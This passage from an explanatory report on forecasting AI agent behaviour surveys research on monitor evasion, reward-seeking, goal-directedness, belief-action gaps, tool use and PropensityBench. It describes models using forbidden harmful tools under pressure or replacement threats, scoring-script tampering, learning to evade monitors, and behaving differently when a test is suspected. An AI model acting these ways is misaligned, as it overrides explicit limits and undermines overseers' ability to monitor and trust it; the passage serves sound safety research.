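which means when q is below 0.2. A monitor that catches a quarter of violations is enough at first. But training also rewards learning to evade it, and once the rate falls to 15 per cent, the rule-breaker earns more. Baum argues that such training favours treating rules as obstacles over treating them as evidence of what people want. An agent that can tell safety training from task training may learn to respect the rules only in the former.

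### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking, in which a model figures out what the grader will reward, has the advantage of working in many environments, which doesn't show when there is only one. Suppose a strategy's weight doubles with every 100 rounds in which it is useful, and each task-specific habit starts with 100 times the weight of reward-seeking. After 1,000 rounds of one task, both the habit for that task and reward-seeking have doubled ten times, so the habit still has 100 times the weight. If the 1,000 rounds are instead divided equally among ten tasks that each need a different habit, each habit doubles only once, while reward-seeking doubles ten times and ends up with about five times the weight of any of them.

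*Physics of RL* explores this in a mathematical toy model. In the model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. More varied training is also the usual fix for goal misgeneralisation. It can teach an agent to go to the coin wherever the coin is, but a reward-seeker will go to the coin too, so the variety doesn't select against reward-seeking.

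Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about how traits spread have been qualitative, and these measurements give researchers a common way to compare and test them. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework in several reinforcement learning set-ups.

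*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests an older equation for the spread of traits, which George Price devised for evolutionary biology. If z is the level of some trait in an answer, and w is the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability, the average level of the trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w Δz] / w̄

where w̄ is the average of w. The first term is selection, which makes a trait more common if answers with it earn more. The second is transmission, which covers changes in the trait within the same answer.

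For example, suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20 per cent of its answers, and 70 per cent of those are correct, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. If an update multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + 0.5 × (reward − average reward), and there is no transmission, the share rises to 20.8 per cent. The equation holds whether or not thinking about the grader causes the better answers. The model may also check its arithmetic more often in those answers, in which case the checking earns the reward and thinking about the grader becomes more common along with it. A diagram that shows only what causes reward would leave out this effect.

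*Trait Hitchhiking* followed features of a small model's internal activity while it learned to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers measured the features at the twelfth layer and trained only later layers, so the features of a given answer stayed fixed and only selection could change their average levels. Over 20 updates, the Price equation accurately tracked these changes. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated which way it would move, but features differed in how far they moved and by what route. They levelled off early, while the model's answers kept improving.

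That is a test over a short stretch of training, on features with no obvious moral weight. A forecast about tampering has to cover much longer runs, and it has to say which of several reward-like goals the model will have. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward on the current task is only one of the motivations that selection could favour. Others nearby carry different risks, and a new option can separate them. Suppose a model that has finished training gets write access to a script whose scores nobody will use for further training:

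| What the model pursues | Rewrites the script in training, if undetected? | Rewrites it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| The finished task | No | No |
| A high score | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping its influence over later versions | Yes | No |

The last two models would have the same training record, including the tampering. Developers who saw the third model leave the script alone after training might wrongly conclude that it cared about the task.

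## Language model agents given unfamiliar tasks and new tools

A language model's tools determine what it can do. With an email tool, for example, it can send a message that it could otherwise only draft. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents in a common open format between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use, judging by downloads. By the end, developers were building 62 per cent of new tool packages with help from AI. Agents therefore keep gaining new options, often in ways that the model's developers did not plan.

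To forecast what an agent will do with a new tool, a modeller could put the user's task in the utility node, add the tool to the decision's domain and calculate the best policy. This only works if the agent pursues the task more or less optimally.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to measure how closely a system fits this assumption. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it optimises a given utility than by guessing at random. The supposition allows for mistakes. For each average utility the agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, since this assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. For one decision, the score is

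max E[log p(D | o) − log(1/n)]

where D is the agent's actual decision, o is what it observes, n is the number of available actions, and the maximum is over these random policies p. Each p chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), as in McFadden's model of commuters, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions.

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can see it goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting p also gives the mouse an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese, which makes β equal to log 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with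 two actions. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well.

A mouse that always goes right gets a goal-directedness score of zero for cheese if the cheese moves about, but 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right. The score therefore describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it was measured. It also depends on which variables the utility function covers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions, so there is no point in measuring how strongly a language model aims to produce its own text. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in small grid worlds, where the score fell as they made an optimal agent act randomly more often.

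We can also use a fitted β to predict how the mouse would respond to a new option. Suppose someone adds a tunnel that leads to the cheese half the time, so its expected utility is 0. If β is log 2, the weights are 2 for going towards the cheese, 1 for the tunnel and 1/2 for going away, so the predicted probabilities are 57, 29 and 14 per cent. This assumes that the mouse is as reliable with the new option as with the old ones, and that it remains four times as likely to go towards the cheese as away from it. Experiments on language models provide evidence about both assumptions.

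### Whether models use the abilities they have

An agent can do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. To separate these, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

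Everitt and colleagues tested their method on a simulated table with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers used the errors from that test to simulate 10,000 towers, each built from the two blocks that an agent with those errors would think were tallest. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the model's towers 16.5, the model would score 0.75. In other tasks, the model had to split the blocks into two towers of similar height, build towers while some of its actions misfired, or do all of this together.

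Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks. Most scored below 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. An agent that measures a 10-centimetre block and a 9-centimetre block only once each will get their order wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent if it measures each ten times. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading of each block, wrote that it should probably take several, then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

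Further readings carried no penalty and would have led to taller towers, so they had value of information, but the models often didn't take them. Perhaps the models choose worse than they could. Or perhaps the utility node is incomplete, because developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, and every reading would then count against that goal. The two explanations lead to different forecasts about a new tool that measures all the blocks at once. A model trained to keep answers short should use the tool, whereas a careless model might not.

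The simulation amounts to a numerical forecast of what each model would achieve at full effort, based on separate measurements of its abilities. The forecast was too high for most models. However, the models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so a forecaster could measure a model's shortfall on one task and use it to adjust the forecast for another. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025. They gave none of the models a new option, and they left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's responses.

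### Beliefs and actions in a maze

An agent can also make a bad move because it has mistaken beliefs about its environment. When Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes, the share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating the maze or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. They then used probes to decode a map of the maze from the model's activations, and worked out the optimal moves for that map. Of the moves that were not optimal in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map.

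Even so, the map matched fewer of the model's moves overall than the real maze did, 82.5 per cent against about 87 per cent. Arghal and colleagues got a better match by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as optimal. For now, a forecaster who knows the real maze would do better to use it than the probes.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured how far the same model's moves departed from what was best given its beliefs. If g(a, s) is the value the agent places on the result of action a in state s, and the average is over the states it thinks possible, then

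gap = max E[g(a′, s)] − E[g(a, s)]

where the maximum is over all available actions a′. Suppose the agent thinks it is on square A with probability 0.7 and on square B with probability 0.3. Going up is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and going right is the reverse. If the agent goes right, it expects 0.3 when it could have expected 0.7, so the gap is 0.4.

Okcu and colleagues tested the assumption that an agent chooses at or near the optimum given its beliefs and its goal. They recorded 3,194 of a language model's moves in a maze with a key and a locked door, using probes to estimate the model's beliefs and inverse reinforcement learning to infer its values. The average gap from that optimum was 0.467 when the model had to move before reasoning and 0.268 when it moved after reasoning. The smaller gap didn't come from more accurate beliefs, at least not ones the probes could detect, because the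 probes identified the model's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13.1 per cent after.

The inferred values are the weak point, because they predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, when guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent. If the values are wrong, a model can look inconsistent when it isn't. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be fully comparable.

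Their other experiments don't depend on these values. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked but still walked into the wall, although three chosen examples can't show how common this is. They also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. The favoured move changed 682 times in the decisions where they also questioned the model about its surroundings, and only 14 of these changes coincided with any of its answers switching between right and wrong. The model therefore rarely changed its choice because it had corrected a mistaken belief about the maze.

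The model's written reasoning had a much larger effect. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to it, a claim that the second-choice move was correct. This changed the favoured move every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70 per cent, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 95 per cent. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Anything that leads a model to write that its second choice is correct can therefore change what it does, even if the diagram's nodes and arrows stay the same.

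### A search agent with three new tools

*ToolAnchor* (Liu, Bi et al., 2026) studied what happens when an agent trained with one set of tools receives more. Tongyi DeepResearch is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to answer hard questions with five tools, including web search and a browser. Liu and colleagues gave it three tools for working with images and tested it on 100 questions about pictures. They compared it with two general-purpose models, including a Qwen3 model of the same size.

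| Average calls per question | Tongyi DeepResearch | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original tools | 34.8 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
| Describe an image | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Locate objects in an image | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Crop an image and search for it | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Share of calls to the new tools | 8% | 38% | 26% |

Liu and colleagues call this behavioural inertia, meaning that an agent falls back on familiar tools and habits when better ones are available. The new tools made up a small share of the agent's tool use mostly because it used its old tools so heavily. It used the image-description tool about as often as Gemini did, but used the other two new tools less. Adding the new tools without retraining the agent raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 7.5 to 16.6 per cent. A modeller would therefore have been wrong to expect the trained policy to ignore the new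 tools, or to use them as well as possible.

To find out what the agent was missing, Liu and colleagues took 100 of its failed attempts at picture questions and changed one decision in each. A stronger model picked the decision and wrote a replacement, using only the information the agent had at that point, and the agent continued from there. It succeeded 23 per cent of the time with replacements from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17 per cent with those from GPT-5, compared with 11 per cent when it continued again from its original decision. When a replacement worked, the agent was able to finish the task but had originally made a poor decision. In one example, it searched for part of a picture, dismissed the useful results as generic and went back to searching the web with text.

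Liu and colleagues then trained the agent on replacements that had led it to succeed, and afterwards applied ordinary reinforcement learning with all the tools. Its accuracy rose to 28.8 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for reinforcement learning alone. An agent that rarely tries a tool has few chances to earn a reward for using it, so retraining doesn't guarantee the optimal policy that incentive analysis describes. A vision model trained for visual search on five times as many examples scored 37.8 per cent, so Liu and colleagues' agent probably still had room to improve.

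Nobody predicted the call counts beforehand, and they don't show how often an optimal agent would have used each tool. The gains from changing single decisions are better evidence that the agent missed opportunities.

### Options that should make no difference

The forecast for the mouse's tunnel assumed that a new option leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the old ones unchanged. In October 2026, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju) tested this assumption on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Its tasks included working out what a bank customer wants. For each text, the paper compared the log-odds between the right answer and its strongest rival before and after adding a third answer.

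Every kind of added answer shifted the log-odds, typically by between 0.20 and 0.52, even when the added answer received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability. A shift of 0.3 turns a probability of 70 per cent into 63 or 76 per cent. As the list grew to 255 answers, the typical shift reached about 1. The effect on the final choice was smaller. In the banking task, adding one unrelated answer changed Jev's top choice in 5 to 6 per cent of cases.

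Rajput and colleagues also ran a version of the red-bus test that added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. Before measuring anything, they fixed two theories' predictions and the rules for scoring them. In cases where both answers had seemed plausible, the right answer started with an average probability of 0.656. The logit model predicts that this falls to about 0.49, because the wrong answer now counts twice. Elimination by aspects, the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory, predicts that it stays the same and that the two wordings of the wrong answer split the remaining probability equally. The right answer's probability fell only to 0.640, but the paraphrase got about a third of the remaining probability instead of half, and both theories failed under the scoring rules.

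Jev sorts texts and doesn't take actions, so these figures may not carry over to agents. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small Qwen language model that read the whole list of answers in its prompt, much as an agent reads a list of tools. Adding one answer typically shifted its log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1. A third model scored each answer separately, and its log-odds barely shifted, but it treated the paraphrase as a fully separate competing answer, as the logit model predicts. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each answer also removed the shifts, but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. A forecaster who asks a model about each tool separately may therefore get stable answers that poorly predict what it picks from a list.

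The useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' mazes are the closest thing to an irrelevant option for an agent. In mazes with nothing to unlock, GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. In the mazes with two equally short routes, it reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time with a key on one route and 75.5 per cent without. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance. The key had a clearer effect on the choice of route, as the model usually took the route with the key.

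### Simulated access to dangerous abilities

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated tools to test what models would do with abilities they don't yet have. Its 979 scenarios cover computer attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-proliferation, in which an AI copies itself or gains resources without human approval. Each scenario has six versions, each with a different kind of pressure, such as a deadline or a threat to replace the model, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

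In each task, the model has two tools that would both get the job done. Its instructions warn that one would cause serious harm and forbid the model from using it. The safe tool always returns an error, which the system attributes to its own software. The model then receives up to 12 messages that increasingly pressure it to finish. Its score is the share of tasks in which it uses the harmful tool at any point.

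If the utility node contained only finishing the task, every model should use the harmful tool once it realised that the safe one didn't work, whereas no model should use it if avoiding harm always came first. Under pressure, the average score was 46.9 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0 per cent. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 scored about 2 per cent. These results fit an agent that weighs harm against the value of finishing and uses the harmful tool when the pressure is high enough. Sehwag and colleagues aimed only to measure behaviour, but they could have tested this explanation by estimating the trade-off from mild pressure and predicting the response to strong pressure.

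Models under pressure also have more chances to misbehave, because they get up to 13 rounds instead of one. A model with a constant 5 per cent chance of using the harmful tool in each round would use it at least once in 49 per cent of 13-round runs, even if the pressure messages had no effect. But Sehwag and colleagues found that misuse often began as soon as the pressure did, so repeated chances probably don't explain the whole increase.

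The names of the tools also mattered. When the harmful tool had an innocent-sounding name, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent, although the tool's function and the warnings were the same. The name should make no difference to an agent that believed the warnings. A modeller who considered only the tool's effects would leave the name out. To include it, the modeller could draw an arrow from the tool's actual harmfulness to its name, so that an innocent name would be evidence that the warnings were exaggerated.

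### What models say they would do

One easy way to try to forecast what a model will do with a new tool is to ask it, following McFadden's advice to ask people about hypothetical choices. In *PropensityBench*, the models called the harmful tools unsafe more than 99 per cent of the time, and many used them anyway. They didn't necessarily contradict themselves, since an agent can think a tool is unsafe and still decide that the task justifies using it. A closer test would be to ask a model whether it would use the tool in a described scenario, then put it in that scenario and compare its answer with what it does. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about taking more readings is closer to a stated plan that the model didn't follow, but it is a single example.

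A model may also suspect a test, as GPT-5.5 did in Højmark and colleagues' experiment. In *PropensityBench*, a tool with an alarming name, a safe alternative that never works and increasingly desperate messages are all clues that the scenario is a test. A suspicious model might behave better than it would with real tools, or it might use the harmful tool freely, believing nobody could get hurt. A score of 47 per cent could therefore overstate or understate the real danger. In a causal diagram, whether the tools are real would be a chance node with an arrow to harm, and the clues would have information links to the decision. The modeller would need to know how the model interprets those clues. This problem hardly affects Liu and colleagues' results because their image tools really worked, but testing a model with a working bioweapon tool would be unsafe.

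### Forecasts that nobody has scored

No study appears to have used a causal influence diagram to predict what a language model agent would do with a new option, and then checked the prediction against the agent's behaviour. Rajput and colleagues scored predictions that they had fixed in advance, but they drew these from theories of choice, and the model they tested takes no actions. The other experiments either interpreted behaviour after measuring it or, like the block simulation, compared it with a standard of full effort.

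*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt to forecast behaviour from a causal model of beliefs and desires. The researchers trained a neural network on the paths of simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places such as shops. The network estimates what each pedestrian wants and which places they believe are open, then predicts a destination from these estimates and the path so far. A researcher can edit a belief, for instance by marking a place as closed, and see how the prediction changes. Marking a place as closed lowered the predicted probability that the pedestrian would go there, though in a complicated way, and changing a pedestrian's desires shifted the predicted destination towards suitable places. But the researchers had programmed the pedestrians to act on beliefs and desires in just this way, and they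 trained the network on the true values of both, which nobody has for a language model.

Liu and colleagues' agent would be a good subject for a proper test. Before adding the image tools, researchers could fit the noisy-optimiser model to the agent's choices among its old tools, measure how much each new tool improves its answers, and predict how often it will use each one. A rival forecast could assume that the agent keeps choosing as it did before. The better forecast would be the one that gave the agent's actual choices a higher average log probability.

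Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent probability that the agent will try an image tool first, and it does so in 60 tasks out of 100. Her forecast scores 0.6 log 0.7 + 0.4 log 0.3 = −0.696, slightly worse than the −0.693 she would have got by predicting 50 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent would have scored −0.673. A diagram can therefore correctly show which tool an agent prefers and still lead to a forecast no better than a coin toss, if the forecaster overestimates how often the agent will act on that preference.
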